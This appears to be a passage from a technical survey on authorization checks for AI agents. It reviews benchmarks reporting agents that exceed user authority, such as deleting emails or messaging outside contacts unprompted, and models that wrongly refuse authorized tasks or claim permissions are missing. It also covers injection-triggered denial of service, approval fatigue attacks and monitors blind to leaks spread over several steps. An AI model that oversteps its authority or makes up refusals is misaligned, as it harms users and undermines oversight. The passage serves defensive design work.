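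Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases of this kind and expands them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. By design, the test software leaves those actions possible. Four models were run on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

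Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with individual configurations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the results don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. The comparison between ordinary pressures and injections is more informative because it holds the rest of the scenario fairly constant.

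Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. More careful agents may ask more often, so this doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping.

A decision point could have stopped the deletions in Emily's inbox only if its input showed that she had asked for suggestions. Every argument in the agent's call was genuine, and only her request contained the limit. An intent certificate of the kind Zhu and Wang propose could have listed reading but not deleting.

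*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite situation, in which structured facts determine the answer, using 135 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, which include sending someone a client's contact list. The memo is identical in both scenarios, but a label identifies its author as a verified colleague in one and an unverified outsider in the other. The agent should send the list only for the colleague. Other pairs change what the user has permission to do. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

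The averages for ten models were:

| What the model or system had | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or permissions | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Source labels and a list of permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| Both, plus a perfect check that blocks unauthorized calls | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Without labels or permissions, both halves look the same to the model, so the 5.8% reflects chance variation. The labels and permissions mainly helped models refuse. The perfect check blocked the remaining unauthorized calls, but no check can make an agent carry out a task that it wrongly declines. Of 500 such failures reviewed, 22% were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the data without mentioning permission. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorization was missing, though the system had not reported one missing. Some failures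 occurred because the test stopped each run after five turns. Excluding those raises the completion rate from 63% to about 67%.

These results support making the allow-or-block decision outside the model whenever the relevant facts are structured. For two of the three kinds of scenario, the perfect check is a lookup in a list of permissions. For the memos, it would require knowing which text caused the call, so it is only an upper limit on how well a real check could do. But SudoBench can't show how often structured facts are enough, because Siu and colleagues wrote every pair so that one structured fact determines the right decision.

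Models can also misjudge what the user has authorized when two requests arrive together. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email thread containing two requests. The user had authorized one but not the other, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user explicitly required approval for outside messages, the rates fell to 12% and zero.

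Approvals can fail even when nobody misreads anything. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. Excluding free text would not have fixed either fault.

### One-way use

A decision point can also read untrusted free text for one-way use, meaning the text may cause a block or a request for approval but never an allow.

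Rank the three results as block < ask < allow. Let x be the free text and z the structured facts. R(z) is the result that fixed rules give without the text, and T(x, z) is the result from a reviewer who reads it. The decision is the more restrictive of the two:

D(x, z) = min(R(z), T(x, z))

If D(x, z) is "allow", both results in the minimum must be "allow", including R(z). Since R doesn't depend on x, the rules allow the same call with any text. The text's author therefore can't gain any permission at this check beyond what the rules give. By the same reasoning, text can't turn a block into a request for approval.

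For the Norwood payment, the rules require the payee account to match the supplier file. The free text "Bank details updated, approved by finance" can't relax that requirement. But a reviewer who reads it could hold even a payment to the account on file until someone finds out whether Norwood has changed banks. Excluding all text would remove this warning.

The proof assumes z is fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who supplies an account number that the rules accept. The attacker can also write bland text that raises no suspicion, and then the rules alone decide the result of the call. The rules therefore have to be safe even if the reviewer never objects.

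The guarantee also covers only one check. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show that a series of permitted actions can break a policy that no single action breaks. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Each proposed meeting time is acceptable, but if the assistant offers different times whenever the user has a confidential interview, the pattern reveals the interview. They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect this kind of leak. In 22 of 60 runs of a separate test, an agent combined permitted steps and disclosed more than the user had consented to. A guard that tracked the combination stopped these disclosures.

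Under one-way use, anyone who can write text that the reviewer reads can cause refusals. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) notes that injected content can deny service to legitimate users by triggering an agent's defenses. Someone who wanted to hurt Norwood could delay every payment by sending the company alarming emails about Norwood.

A block can also cost the user money when it comes halfway through a task. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a deposit on an apartment and then deals with the letting agency's agent. That agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, so a monitor stops the process. The block protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit without being given a choice. Bhatia and Neuman propose that before such a loss, the system should explain what it has completed and what it can't undo, and let the user decide.

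Requests for approval have a different weakness, which is that people approve most of them by habit. If text triggers a request for a call that the rules already allow, careless approval gives the attacker nothing new. Careless approval is dangerous when the rules require the request, such as for a payment to an account not on file. An attacker could trigger dozens of harmless requests so that the manager is clicking automatically when the harmful one arrives. A company could reduce this risk by sending the two kinds of request to different people. The approval dialog must also leave out the untrusted text, which could otherwise persuade the person to approve the call.
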